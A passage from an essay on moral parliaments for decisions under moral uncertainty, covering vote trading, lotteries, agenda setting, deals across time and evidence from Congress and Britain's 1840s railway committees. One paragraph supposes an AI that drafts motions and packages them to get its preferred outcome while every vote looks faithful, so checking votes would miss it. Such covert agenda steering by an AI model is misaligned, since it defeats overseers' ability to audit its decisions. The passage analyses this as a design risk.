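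This undercuts Newberry and Ord's claim that the device would continue to resist the tyranny of the majority. Minorities keep their bargaining power only over compromises that end up with the most votes. If they make concessions to gain a larger share of a vote they then lose, the majority gets those concessions for nothing. Bostrom's description of weaker theories concentrating their influence suggests that minorities would make such trades.

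A majority can also lose out if delegates expect a lottery but the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord mention a person with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it. They use the case to criticise the rule of following one's most probable theory, under which this person would act as an egoist. They add that a parliament avoids the problem if the ten versions agree about the choice at hand. But suppose that each version favours a slightly different option. In a parliament of 100 delegates, each of these options gets nine votes, and the egoists win with ten. The utilitarians could prevent this by agreeing on one option. But if they expect a lottery, they believe that some utilitarian option already has a 90% chance, so they see little to gain from settling their small differences.

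The false belief doesn't help the delegates in the six-proposal example either. Without trading, they expect 4/3 each and would actually get 2, because every proposal has a majority. They trade because they think it benefits them, but after the first three trades they expect 2/3 each and would actually get 0.

### Could real people's delegates be fooled?

When the parliament exists only in one person's imagination, none of this deceives anyone, and the only question is whether the stipulated belief leads to good decisions.

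Newberry and Ord accept that delegates acting for real people could discover the trick, and it might not take them long. In a genuine lottery, a delegation with 30% of the votes on each of ten separate issues has less than a 3% chance of losing all ten. A delegation with 10% of the votes would need to lose 29 times in a row before the chance of such a run fell below 5%, but it could find out sooner by noticing that the larger blocs never lost.

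A designer could erase the memories of simulated delegates after each session so that they never saw the pattern. Delegates built on language models might still know about the device, since Bostrom published it on a blog in 2009. The people they represent would also keep their memories, and would see their delegates give up votes on schools and parks for a larger share of a vote on religious freedom, a share that never won anything. If these people knew the actual rule, they would refuse most of these bargains, so a delegate that accepted them would not be representing them faithfully. If the operator hid the rule from them too, it would mislead the public about how much their votes are worth.

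If the operator told the delegates the truth, a majority bloc would again have no reason to bargain. To give the bloc a reason honestly, the operator could hold a real lottery and accept the bad results. For some decisions, such as budgets, it could instead divide the outcome in proportion to the votes. But many outcomes, such as a chapel roof, are of little use when divided, so those decisions would still need a lottery.

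## Which decisions should be bargained over together, and when?

Delegates can trade only across decisions they consider together, whether their parliament uses majority rule or a lottery. Jenny's compromise, for example, is possible only because she considers the killing and the donation at the same time. A value parliament that runs for years will face thousands of decisions, and its designers have to choose how many to include in each round of bargaining.

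Newberry and Ord see a dilemma. If the parliament takes decisions one at a time, it can make a series of decisions that every delegate likes less than another available series. A theory's seats depend only on its credence, so the parliament can't tell from a single decision that one theory's delegates care little about it and would give way in return for getting their way on a later one. In the town, for example, separate votes reject all three of the proposals that are each worth +5 to their sponsors and −2 to everyone else, although every delegate would gain if all three passed.

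The problem shrinks as the parliament bargains over more decisions together. According to Newberry and Ord, it disappears if one bargain covers every choice the person will ever make, but such a bargain would be too complex to give practical guidance. Ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. If preferences are separable, a delegate can describe its view of all thirty decisions with thirty numbers, but the delegates still have to find a deal among the billion combinations. They also don't know what most of the decisions in a lifetime will be, so they would have to agree on what to do in every situation that might arise.

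Bargaining over every decision at once doesn't guarantee a good result unless all the delegates bargain together. Riker and Brams's delegates did better with six separate votes than by trading in pairs across all six proposals. Bargaining over more decisions gives delegates more chances to help each other, but also more chances to make deals at a third delegate's expense.

Newberry and Ord recommend that a person use common sense and convene the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. They accept that this leaves a theoretical defect, but think any method that avoids fanaticism will probably have one. They cite a 2013 result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that every way of handling uncertainty about facts either lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate, is too timid in pursuing large payoffs, or ranks options inconsistently from one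 choice to the next. Parliaments can rank options inconsistently because majority preferences can form a cycle.

### The answer depends on the grouping

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found a similar problem when they replaced voting with the Nash bargaining rule. Suppose Jenny considers only her donation, and let *q* be the probability that she gives the money to reduce extinction risk. Measured from each theory's worst outcome, utilitarianism gains 19*q* and common-sense morality gains 1 − *q*. With equal credences, the rule picks the *q* that maximises

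√(19*q* × (1 − *q*)),

which is one half. The 19 makes no difference, because it multiplies the result by the same amount whatever *q* is. Jenny therefore flips a coin, even though the donation matters far more to utilitarianism than the killing does. She flips another coin for the killing, and each theory can expect 0. If she considers both choices together, the same rule picks the compromise that gives each theory 9.

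Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining. They agree that a description of all of Jenny's choices would be the most fundamental, but nobody can use it in practice. Jenny has to work with a smaller description, and any particular one seems arbitrary. They conclude that a usable theory should give the same kind of answer under many different descriptions, a condition they call "small-world consistency".

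Maximising expected choiceworthiness meets this condition if the theories agree that the issues are separable, because the score for two decisions is then the sum of their separate scores. If Jenny treats the theories' points as comparable, reducing extinction risk and letting the two die each win by 19 to 1. She reaches the compromise whether she considers the choices together or separately.

But this requires a common scale that doesn't change with the grouping. Suppose Jenny uses Lockhart's method, which gives every theory the same range. If she considers the donation alone, the 19 and the 1 both become 1, and the theories tie. They also tie if she considers the killing alone. If she considers both choices together, the compromise wins. Some versions of the rival approach therefore depend on grouping too. Newberry and Ord note that their dilemma closely resembles the choice between narrow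 and broad ways of setting the scale.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, partly because of this problem. In the version of their paper published in 2024, they concluded instead that bargaining is not obviously superior, but "neither is it clearly inferior" (quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues).

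*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) defends an approach in which theories receive shares of a person's resources in proportion to credence and then bargain. In Plant's example, a student has 40% credence in a theory that prioritises preventing human extinction and 60% in one that prioritises reducing poverty. If the student considers career and donations separately, each theory claims its share of both, but a career divided between two fields may achieve little in either. If the student considers them together, the theories might agree on a career in one field and larger donations to the other. Plant thinks the difference shows only that planning is complicated, as it is even for people with no moral doubts.

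That is a reasonable reply for one person, who can look for the most important connections between their own choices. The example also suggests that grouping two decisions helps most when the delegates disagree about which one matters more, or when dividing each decision separately would waste resources.

The reply is weaker when the delegates represent rival groups, because a seemingly neutral choice about which decisions to combine can determine who wins. In the town, that choice would settle the dispute before anyone voted. Nature and Heritage would like to vote on the reserve and the chapel repair as one package, without the rebate, while Thrift would want all three proposals in the package.

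### The power to form packages

Someone who controls the packages can make every delegate worse off without any vote trading. Casella and Macé describe an example from a 2017 paper by the economists Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia. Three issues are each worth +3 to one voter and −2 to each of the other two. An agenda setter, who decides what the voters vote on, wants to pass all three issues.

Suppose the issues are the reserve, the chapel repair and the rebate. The delegates reject each one by two to one when they vote on them separately. A package of all three would give every delegate 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so everyone would reject that too. The agenda setter instead cuts each proposal in half and combines the halves into three bills.

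| Bill | Nature | Heritage | Thrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the reserve and half the chapel repair | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Half the reserve and half the rebate | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Half the chapel repair and half the rebate | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total if all three bills pass | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each bill benefits two delegates and passes by two votes to one. All three bills therefore pass in full, and each delegate ends up with −1. Nobody has misled the delegates. Each votes for the two bills that help it, and is right to support each one whether or not the other bills pass.

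If a proposal benefits its sponsor by *s* and harms every other delegate by *c*, each bill gives each of its two supporters (*s* − *c*)/2, while all three bills together give every delegate *s* − 2*c*. The agenda setter can therefore harm everyone whenever *c* is between half of *s* and *s*. In the same range, each pair of delegates had a reason to trade votes, although passing everything would hurt them all. An agenda can thus cause the same harm as a series of bad trades, even in a parliament that forbids trading.

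An agenda setter can also add proposals that almost nobody wants. A package of the whole reserve and the whole chapel repair gives Nature and Heritage a gain of 1 each, so it would still pass if the agenda setter added something that reduced each gain by slightly less than 1. Casella and Macé report a more general result by Câmara and Eguia: the agenda setter's best agenda never leaves a majority strictly better off than voting issue by issue. If it did, the agenda setter could use up some of that gain by adding more of what the voters dislike. This holds when voters would reject a package of all the issues, at least one bill can pass, and voters have strict preferences.

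In the example, the agenda setter knows all the voters' stakes, which a human chair would usually have to guess. The operator of a simulated parliament might be able to read the delegates' stakes directly, or rerun the vote with different packages until one passed.

In an AI's value parliament, whoever turns a situation into motions chooses which decisions are bargained over together. That could be the developer who writes the procedure, the company that deploys the system, the user who phrases the question, or the AI itself. An AI that drafts the motions and slightly prefers one outcome could get its way even if every delegate voted exactly as its constituents wished, so checking the votes would not reveal the problem. An auditor would also need to see which other packages the AI could have offered.

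Newberry and Ord let delegates introduce new options within a motion, but this wouldn't help here unless delegates could also combine motions. If they could, all three would vote to merge the bills and then reject the result. But the same power would also let Nature and Heritage form a package without Thrift. Letting delegates rearrange the agenda would protect the parliament from an outside agenda setter while giving more power to whichever delegates could form a majority. Omnibus bills cause a similar problem in legislatures, some of which try to limit them by requiring each bill to cover a single subject.

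Dividing proposals works best for budgets and other things that divide easily. The table assumes that half a chapel repair is worth half as much as a whole one. If half a repair is useless, a delegate's view of one bill depends on whether another passes, and the delegates may see what the agenda setter is doing.

### Bargains about later decisions

Delegates can also group decisions that come at different times by making promises about the later ones. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd, 2022) gives an example with two theories that have 50% credence each. A person has 100 units of money to spend now and will receive another 100 later. The money can buy D or E now, and E or F later. One theory values D, E and F at 10, 2 and 1 per unit, and the other at 1, 2 and 10.

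If each theory controls half the money and always buys the best available good by its own standards, the person buys 50 units of D, 100 of E and 50 of F. Each theory gets 500 + 200 + 50 = 750. If the theories instead agree to spend everything on D now and everything on F later, each gets 1,100.

Lloyd argues that the person should still buy F later even if they broke the agreement by buying too little D. On this view, the theory that favours D has received what it bargained for, because the agreement determined what the person ought to have done. This may be acceptable for theories in one person's head, but a community that received nothing for its concession would probably want more than an acknowledgement that it had been owed something.

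Promises are harder to judge when the delegates don't know what the future will be like. In 2014, the computer engineer Wei Dai described a puzzle about such promises. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but the best estimate had since fallen to something like 10<sup>120</sup> operations. Wei Dai imagined two people who had earlier thought a vastly larger universe was as likely as one of this size. Tom, a utilitarian, cares enormously about what happens if the universe is vast. Eve, an egoist, cares mostly about her own near future. Tom promises Eve his entire $1 million if the universe turns out to be small, and she promises him $100,000 if it turns out to be vast. Both think they have made a good deal.

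Delegates in a value parliament could trade votes in one possible universe for votes in another. Suppose a Cosmic delegation and a Local delegation have 50 votes each, and each vote controls 1% of the resources. A vote is worth 1 to both delegations in a small universe, but in a vast universe it is worth 1,000 to Cosmic and still 1 to Local. Cosmic could then give Local all 50 of its votes in the small universe in exchange for 40 of Local's votes in the vast one.

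| Delegation | Deal | Votes if small | Votes if vast | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic | No | 50 | 50 | 25,025 |
| Cosmic | Yes | 0 | 90 | 45,000 |
| Local | No | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Local | Yes | 100 | 10 | 55 |

Both delegations gain in expectation, but if the universe then turns out to be small, Cosmic controls nothing. Wei Dai still cared about using the universe's resources well, even in the small universe we seem to have. Should someone in this position stop caring because their imaginary delegates would have traded that concern away?

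A person is supposed to act on what the delegates in their head would agree to, even though those delegates never make any deals. Objecting that they never made this one therefore doesn't help, and the objection wouldn't apply to an AI's parliament that had recorded a real agreement. Requiring deals to respond to new facts doesn't help either, because this deal already moves votes according to the size of the universe, and both sides wanted it for that reason.

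A better reply is that people should change their priorities when they learn such facts, even without an imaginary contract. A philanthropist who discovers that the future is smaller than expected may reasonably spend less on it. This makes the direction of the change less strange, but it doesn't explain why a view the person still takes seriously should lose all its influence.

The same kind of deal could divide control of AI systems. Suppose one of a hundred systems has 80% of the total impact. Before anyone knows which one, a delegate for a duty-based theory and a delegate for a theory on which only total consequences matter each have half the influence over every system. The duty-based delegate cares equally about how each system behaves, so it would give up the powerful one for full control of the other 99. The other delegate would agree, because its share of the total impact would rise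 from 50% to 80%. Both would gain by their own standards, but duties against lying or killing would no longer constrain the system that could do the most damage.

### Should old deals bind after the facts change?

The puzzle also came up in an online discussion of Plant's proposal, where one participant suggested that a person should honour only the contracts their delegates would have made earlier if they had known what they know now. Lloyd develops this idea and says it prevents a person from being ruled by "the dead hand of her past evidence".

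In the puzzle, Cosmic would never have given up its votes in the small universe if it had known the universe was small. The old deal therefore lapses and Cosmic keeps its 50 votes. Deals like the one over D and F survive because they never depended on a mistake about the future.

But the rule also cancels the deal if the universe is vast, since Local wouldn't have given up 40 votes in that case if it had known. Each delegation is back to 50 votes either way, and their expected values fall from 45,000 and 55 to 25,025 and 50. Given what they knew at the start, both would have preferred to keep the deal. The rule removes the absurd result but brings back the problem joint bargaining was meant to solve, which is that the delegates end up with a plan they all like less than another available plan.

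Lloyd gives a more detailed example in which the deal resembles insurance. Two theories again have 50% credence each. The person has 100 units to spend on G or H now, and a 20% chance of receiving another 100 to spend on I or J. Each unit has the following value:

| Theory | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −16 |
| Theory 2 | 1 | 2 | −6 | 1 |

Without a deal, the expected value is 0 for Theory 1 and 100 for Theory 2. Theory 1's delegates mainly worry that Theory 2's delegates will spend their half of any later money on J. Theory 1's delegates therefore agree to buy H instead of G now, and Theory 2's delegates promise to move 25.21 of their 50 later units from J to I. The deal raises the expected value to 35.71 for Theory 1 and 114.71 for Theory 2.

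Suppose the extra money arrives. If the theories had known it would, Theory 2 would have promised to move only 5.04 units. The original promise was five times as large because Theory 2 had only a one in five chance of having to keep it. Lloyd thinks the person should now follow the smaller promise and buy 55.04 units of I rather than 75.21.

This looks much less attractive for Theory 1, which gives up 50 points at the start whether or not the money arrives. With the smaller promise, it gets back only about 17 points on average, so its expected value is about −33, compared with 0 without a deal. Theory 2's expected value rises to about 143. An insurance company could use the same reasoning to avoid paying for a fire, since it wouldn't have sold the policy at that price if it had known the house would burn down.

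Theory 1 would refuse the deal if it foresaw this. Lloyd stipulates that the imagined theories believe their contracts about later choices will be strictly enforced. As in Bostrom's imaginary lottery, the delegates bargain on a false belief, and a delegate that relies on it can lose.

Lloyd treats changes in moral belief the same way. If the person loses confidence in a theory after its delegate has made a concession, the delegate should get less in return. The person works out what the delegates would have agreed to if the person's present credences had applied all along. This makes sense for someone who has rejected a theory and sees no reason to keep serving it.

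Recalculating a deal from each side's present size makes less sense when the sides are groups of people. Suppose a religious community gives way on schools this year in return for support on burial grounds next year, and some of its members then move away. If the parliament recalculates the deal, those who remain have already made the full concession but get only part of the return. A group that expects to grow would also have a reason to delay both collecting what others owe it and making its own concessions until it has more seats.

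The case for revising old deals is strongest when the delegates represent theories that one person is undecided between. A broken promise can't harm a theory, and the person wants to do what seems right on present evidence. When delegates represent people who have made sacrifices, the parliament needs a better reason to cancel a deal than one side's regret.

Early deals can also be fairer because the delegates don't yet know who will be able to exploit the others. In the town example with three proposals worth +5 and −2, suppose only one pair will get the chance to trade, and each pair is equally likely to get it. Each delegate can then expect (3 + 3 − 4)/3, or two thirds of a point. All three would do better to agree in advance to pass everything, which gives each of them a certain 1. Once Nature and Heritage learn that they are the pair who can trade, they would rather do so and get 3 points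 each. Under the hindsight rule, they could say they wouldn't have made the agreement had they known, and Thrift would lose the protection it had bargained for.

A parliament could keep some of this benefit by enforcing early deals but limiting how much each delegation can give up. If Cosmic could trade away only half of its 50 votes in the small universe, it might give those 25 for 20 of Local's votes in the vast one. Cosmic's expected value would be 35,012.5 and Local's would be 52.5, so each would get half the gain from the full deal. Cosmic would keep 25 votes in the small universe, and Local would keep 30 in the vast one.

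## What has vote trading done in real legislatures?

Any legislature that pays for local projects out of general taxes has something in common with the township of a hundred farmers in a model Gordon Tullock first published in 1959. The chapter on Econlib starts with the case where the farmers don't bargain. Each farmer decides how well the township should maintain all its roads, given the cost, and votes for any repair needed to reach that standard. Every road then ends up at the standard the median farmer prefers, with half the township wanting better roads and half wanting worse.

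But the farmers along one road can do better by voting for every repair to their own road and against all the others. Their neighbours copy them. Suppose 51 farmers agree to repair only their own roads. The other 49, who still vote by the old standard, pay taxes for these repairs but never get their own roads fixed. They can break up the majority by promising two of its members excellent roads, but the new majority is just as easy to break up. No fixed coalition lasts, so the farmers on each road make separate deals with just enough others to win, and these deals overlap.

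A calculation shows why they overspend. Suppose the farmers consider spending another $100 on each road, and every road serves the same number of farmers. A deal among 51 farmers covers 51% of the roads, so the farmers on any one of them expect to pay $51 between them. They agree if the work on their own road is worth more than that to them. But the farmers on the other roads make similar deals, so every road gets the work and the farmers on each road pay $100. If the work is worth $60 to them, they lose $40. Requiring 75 votes would raise the amount they expect to pay to $75, and requiring unanimity would raise it to the full $100, but larger majorities are harder to assemble.

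Buchanan and Tullock argue that even farmers who foresee this would not hold back, because whoever moves first gains in the meantime. They also find a flaw in the idea that fear of imitation would stop the first farmer. The same fear should stop a second farmer from following, so the first would have nothing to worry about.

The bargains can still be an improvement if a minority cares intensely about good roads throughout the township and the majority only mildly prefers lower taxes. Buchanan and Tullock also suggest that the farmers could agree on a repair formula or let a few people decide. They think this works only for closely related decisions, because no formula could weigh irrigation in the American West against dredging Baltimore's harbour.

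In 1981, Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen developed a more general model of pork-barrel spending, which is public money for projects that mainly benefit one district. Their legislature has *n* districts. Each member chooses the size of a project for their own district, the legislature passes all the projects together, and everyone shares the cost. Suppose a project of size *x* brings its district a benefit of *b*(*x*) and costs *c*(*x*) in total. The efficient size is where the last dollar spent brings a dollar of benefit, or

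*b*′(*x*) = *c*′(*x*).

But the district pays only one *n*th of the bill, so its member prefers the size at which

*b*′(*x*) = *c*′(*x*)/*n*.

With ten districts, the member wants to keep spending until the last dollar brings only ten cents of benefit, and with a hundred districts, only one cent. This is worse than in Tullock's township, where a farmer who wants a better road has to support better roads for 50 others. Here, the other projects pass anyway, so a member gives up almost nothing by asking for a larger one.

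### Finding trades that nobody records

These models show how trading could waste money, but not how often legislators trade. Trades are hard to count because legislators have reasons to hide them, since voters and colleagues may resent a member who helps an opponent. A member could also vote for a dam as part of a deal or just because they believe it is worth building, and the return favour may come years later on an unrelated bill. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, note that legislative histories are full of examples of vote trading, but that it is hard to measure how common it is.

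Stratmann (1992), in *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting*, looked for trades statistically, using votes on US farm programmes. Suppose representatives of sugar-growing districts tend to support peanut growers, and representatives of peanut-growing districts tend to support sugar growers. If this holds after accounting for everything else known about the representatives and their districts, a deal is a plausible explanation. Stratmann predicted how each member would vote on one issue, then checked whether that prediction helped to explain the member's vote on another. Stratmann found trading coalitions on some votes but not on others. With this method, the researcher has to guess in advance which issues members might have traded, out of an enormous number of possible combinations.

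Abler (1989), in *Vote trading on farm legislation in the U.S. House*, studied votes from 1985 and 1986 and found an active coalition between tobacco, sugar, peanut and dairy farmers and representatives of the poor. Wheat, rice and cotton farmers were much less involved, and feed grain farmers weren't involved at all. This fits a well-known story in which urban members of Congress voted for farm subsidies and, in return, rural members voted for food stamps, which help poor Americans buy food. According to *Logrolling in an Institutional Context*, there is abundant anecdotal evidence for this trade, and members of all kinds seem to agree that they made deals.

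Political parties can help members find such bargains. *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress* (Stratmann 1995), a later study of votes on urban, labour and farm interests, found that trading was widespread, that it changed many Democrats' votes, and that their party helped to arrange it.

A vote along party lines can also hide trading. The Senate's final vote on the Smoot–Hawley Tariff of 1930 was largely partisan, and some scholars concluded that the tariff was mainly a party measure. *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* (Irwin and Kroszner, 1996) instead examined the Senate's votes on individual goods. It found that coalitions of senators whose states had otherwise unrelated interests succeeded in raising tariffs.

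### Nine million votes in Congress

In *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, Guerrero and Matter (2016) searched for trades in more than 9 million votes cast over 40 years in the US Senate and House of Representatives. They did not choose the issues in advance.

Guerrero and Matter began with votes decided by a wide margin, where members have little reason to trade, and used these to place each member on a single political scale. From this they predicted how members would vote when the margin was five votes or fewer. They treated an unexpected yes vote as a possible favour to the bill's sponsors and cosponsors, then checked whether any of them had also unexpectedly voted yes on a bill that the member had sponsored.

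Some favours will seem to be returned by chance. Guerrero and Matter therefore simulated unexpected votes at random and compared the results with the real ones. On their index, 0 means no more reciprocity than chance would produce and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.019 in the Senate and 0.008 in the House, both small but statistically significant. They identified the following likely trades:

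| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Members involved | 140 (37%) | 538 (31%) |
| Bills affected | 173 (6.0%) | 228 (2.1%) |
| Votes traded | 810 (0.07%) | 4,114 (0.05%) |
| Share of trades between parties | 63% | 42% |
| Average years between a favour and its possible return | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Very few votes were traded, but all of them were cast in close contests, where a handful can decide the result. Guerrero and Matter suggest that senators trade more because their six-year terms give them time to build trust. Trading within and between the parties fell sharply in the most recent Congresses, when polarisation was high. That fits the earlier point that polarisation makes good trades harder to find.

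The method doesn't count packages, favours exchanged before a bill reaches a vote, or votes to defeat a bill. It may also count some trades that never happened. Suppose a liberal and a conservative both represent districts with large harbours. Each might support the other's harbour bill because they both like harbours, but on a scale that runs only from left to right, these votes could look like an exchange of favours. Guerrero and Matter accept that they can't confirm individual trades.

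### Old classmates

Researchers have also looked for trades among legislators who have a reason to trust each other. In *Logrolling in Congress* (2023), Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini studied House votes from 2005 to 2015, treating two members as connected if they had graduated from the same school or university within four years of each other. In a similar 2014 study of the Senate, Lauren Cohen and Christopher Malloy judged how much a bill mattered to a senator partly by whether companies in the affected industry were based in the senator's state.

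Battaglini and colleagues compared different votes on the same bill, which reduced the risk of mistaking a shared interest in the bill for the influence of former classmates. Members were more likely to vote yes when most of their former classmates did, although this effect was about a seventh as large as that of their party's leaders. The classmates' effect was ten times as large when the party's leaders took no position as when they took one. Former classmates had the most influence on bills that mattered little to the member, and the least on bills that mattered both to the member and to the member's party or other colleagues.

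We would expect this pattern of influence if members gave up votes that mattered little to them. But a member who knows little about a bill may also follow a well-informed friend without expecting anything in return, and we can't tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right.

Battaglini and colleagues also found that neither the members who received support nor those who gave it became more effective at getting their own bills through Congress. However, both groups were more likely to win promotion to powerful committees, party leadership or higher office. The researchers suggest that legislators use their votes to show loyalty and help allies advance. If so, the rewards of trading may partly be career advancement rather than legislation.

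In the European Union, negotiators can make similar exchanges more openly by settling several laws as a package. Raya Kardasheva's 2013 study, *Package Deals in EU Legislative Politics*, examined how the European Parliament used such deals to influence laws on which governments only had to consult it. Parliament could offer to approve laws it had the power to veto in return for concessions on those it couldn't veto.

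### What trading did to Britain's railways

Most of these studies test whether legislators trade votes, not whether the trades make anyone better off. Subsidies and tariffs passed by trading votes may well harm consumers and taxpayers, but a model of voting doesn't measure that harm. The clearest attempt to measure it concerns Britain in the 1840s, when investors rushed to fund new railways and Parliament had to approve each line.

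Parliament received almost 720 applications to build railways in the sessions of 1845 and 1846. It divided them among committees of five MPs and barred anyone from judging a railway in which they had invested or that would run through their constituency. This stopped MPs from voting directly for their own interests, but it also gave them votes to trade, because each committee member had power over railways that meant little to him while other MPs had power over the ones he wanted. In 1847, the newspaper *The Sun* described how the member for Yorkshire could judge a Cornish railway while the member for Cornwall judged one in Yorkshire.

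Viscount Pollington, the MP for Pontefract, for example, sat on the committee that considered the Reading, Guildford and Reigate railway. Ross Donnelly Mangles, the MP for Guildford, had invested several thousand pounds in that line. Mangles sat on the committee that considered an extension through Pontefract. Each committee approved its line, though nobody knows whether the two men made a deal.

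Esteves and Geisler Mesevage identified all the pairs and groups of three MPs in which such deals were possible, then tested whether an MP's favoured railways did better when his potential partners' did. MPs had usually acquired their interests long before they knew which committee they would join, so they couldn't have chosen their investments to create trading opportunities. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage also found no sign that MPs had arranged to place their friends on the right committees.

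They estimate that trading produced about 37 extra approvals in each session, or nearly a quarter of all the approved railways they studied. For 1845, they could also take account of government engineers' recommendations on which railways to approve. This didn't change the overall result, so it seems unlikely that the MPs were simply choosing the same good railways.

To see whether the trades did harm, Esteves and Geisler Mesevage compared share prices. In their preferred analysis, they adjusted prices for the money shareholders still had to pay on their shares. Companies that MPs could have approved through trading were worth 16% less than similar companies. Using actual market prices, the gap was 31%. Results were less clear in simpler versions of the adjusted comparison, and in two of them the difference was not statistically significant.

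The larger estimate of the total loss assumes that a quarter of 393 approved projects owed their approval to vote trading. At an average authorised capital of £0.4 million per project and a 16% loss, investors lost about £6.3 million, a little over 1% of Britain's annual GDP. If most unlisted companies raised only their initial deposits, the loss was about a third of 1% of GDP.

These figures are uncertain, since only about a fifth of the companies had share prices to compare. They also measure what investors lost rather than what society lost. Some of the money went to landowners and contractors, and a railway can be useful to its passengers even if it is a bad investment. But the figures leave out any lasting harm from a badly planned network. The historian Mark Casson estimates that 13,000 miles of track could have provided the same social benefits as the roughly 20,000 miles companies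 built.

There is fairly good evidence that legislators trade votes, but very little on whether this helps or harms people overall. The railway study supports Riker and Brams's warning that people outside a trade can suffer large losses. It doesn't show that everyone lost, as in their paradox, because the MPs and towns that got their railways may have gained. It also doesn't show how harmful trading usually is. Researchers tend to look for trades in farm subsidies, tariffs and other policies they already suspect are wasteful. Deals that helped a threatened minority, like Buchanan and Tullock's imagined defence of the Southern Democrats, may be just as common but attract less study.

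### Attempts to restrict logrolling

Most US state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject, partly to prevent legislators from combining unpopular proposals into a package that can pass. Deciding what counts as one subject is difficult. A road and a bridge might both belong to "transport", and almost anything could belong to "the economy". The rule prevents little if courts define a subject broadly, but a narrow definition gives judges more power over which compromises legislators can make.

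Even a strict rule only stops delegates from combining proposals into a package. Nature and Heritage could still trade votes by promising to support each other in separate votes on the reserve and the chapel repair. Their deal would be riskier, because one of them would have to vote first and trust the other, but Thrift would still lose if both kept their word. The rule would also prevent the delegates from combining three proposals so that everyone benefited.

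Congress tried a different restriction in 2011, when it stopped using earmarks, which direct money to particular local projects. Party leaders had used earmarks to win votes for larger bills. Congress brought them back in 2021 but required members to publish their requests and declare that they had no financial interest in them. It also capped the total at 1% of discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year.

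The earmark ban could save only a limited amount, because earmarks had made up roughly 1% of federal spending or less. It also didn't stop members from asking government agencies directly to fund projects in their districts. Supporters of earmarks argued that without them, leaders found it harder to build majorities for necessary legislation. In 2013, a deadlock in Congress shut down much of the government. Figures cited by Guerrero and Matter put the estimated cost at 0.3% or more of that quarter's GDP.

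It's hard to know how much the ban contributed to such deadlocks. Polarisation was increasing at the same time, and the Tea Party movement had divided the Republicans. Guerrero and Matter cite these causes when discussing the decline in trading. Their method would also miss most of what the ban changed, since it doesn't count local projects that leaders add to a larger bill. If the ban did reduce trading, we would still need to know whether the lost deals would have funded wasteful bridges or passed budgets that most people wanted.

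### Legislators and value delegates

Value delegates have no home districts, but they could still face the same temptation to overspend as members of Congress if they pay for projects from a shared budget. Suppose ten equal delegations share an AI system's budget and each can propose a project that mainly serves its own values. If they pass all the projects together, each delegation pays only a tenth of the cost of its own project. If each delegation instead pays for its projects from its own share of the budget, it has to consider the full cost.

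Many moral decisions harm some delegates' values much more than others'. If a parliament permits factory farming, the delegates for animal welfare may regard this as a disaster while other delegates hardly mind. Formulas based on equal shares of the cost are of little use for such decisions. The effect of a trade depends on how much each non-trader objects, as in the earlier examples with Thrift.

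Value delegates would also lack some of the motives that may make legislators trade badly, such as protecting their railway shares or winning a promotion. Their trades might therefore follow the stakes of their value systems more closely than MPs' trades follow voters' interests. But this wouldn't make them consider anyone else's interests, and Tullock's farmers overspent even without corrupt motives.

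Value delegates might trade often, even though few trades have been found in Congress. Legislators have to keep their deals quiet and sometimes wait years for the return favour, so they rely on parties and old friendships. Value delegates may have neither, but they won't need them if the parliament can transfer votes automatically, because both sides of a trade could then take effect at once.

The operator of a simulated parliament could also collect much better evidence than researchers have for Congress. It could record every trade, run the same votes again without trading, and compare how each delegation fared by its own standards. This would show whether trading had made every delegation worse off, even without a common scale for their stakes. The results would be reliable only if delegates reported their stakes honestly.

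Britain's railway committees also suggest a problem with dividing decisions among small panels and keeping each delegation off the panels that decide the issues it cares about most. This would stop a delegation from judging its own case, but it would fill every panel with delegates who had little to lose by trading their votes. To prevent those trades, a designer would also have to stop delegates on different panels from making deals, or keep them from knowing who was deciding which issue.

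## Can a delegate gain by lying, threatening or breaking deals?

The town's delegates have mostly told the truth about their stakes and kept their word, though real bargainers have reasons to lie and break deals. A delegate that reports its stakes honestly makes good trades easier to find, but it also shows the others how little they need to offer it.

### Pretending to care

In the first example, with only the reserve and the chapel repair, suppose that Nature slightly favours the repair because swifts nest in the tower. Its stake in the repair is then +1 instead of −1. Without a trade, Nature and Heritage vote the repair through, and the reserve fails. But Heritage doesn't know about the swifts. If Nature claims that its stake in the repair is −1, Heritage will trade its vote on the reserve for a vote that Nature would have cast anyway.

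| What Nature does | Nature | Heritage | Thrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes honestly, with no trade | +1 | +5 | −2 |
| Feigns opposition and trades | +6 | +4 | −4 |
| Votes against the repair, with no trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nature gains 5 points by lying, while Heritage loses 1 and Thrift loses 2. If the delegates' points are on a common scale, the lie raises the total from 4 to 6. But a delegate can also gain by lying when the resulting trade lowers the total. If the reserve were worth only 2 points to Nature, Nature would still gain 2 points by lying, and the total would fall from 4 to 3.

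Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that any voting rule that picks one winner without using chance sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting its preferences, if at least three outcomes can win and voters may rank them in any order. The only exception is a rule that makes one voter a dictator.

The theorem doesn't apply if preferences are separable and delegates decide each issue by a separate majority vote without trading. As Casella and Macé note, each voter then does best to support the proposals it likes and oppose the rest. Under proportional chances voting without bargaining, a delegate also can't do better than vote for its favourite option. In both cases, delegates have a reason to lie only when they can bargain.

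Rules that rely on delegates to report how much they care have the same weakness, even without bargaining. Newberry and Ord point out that maximising expected choiceworthiness can be seen as a parliament in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins, with strategic voting forbidden. In one version, each delegate gives its worst option 0 and its best option 1.

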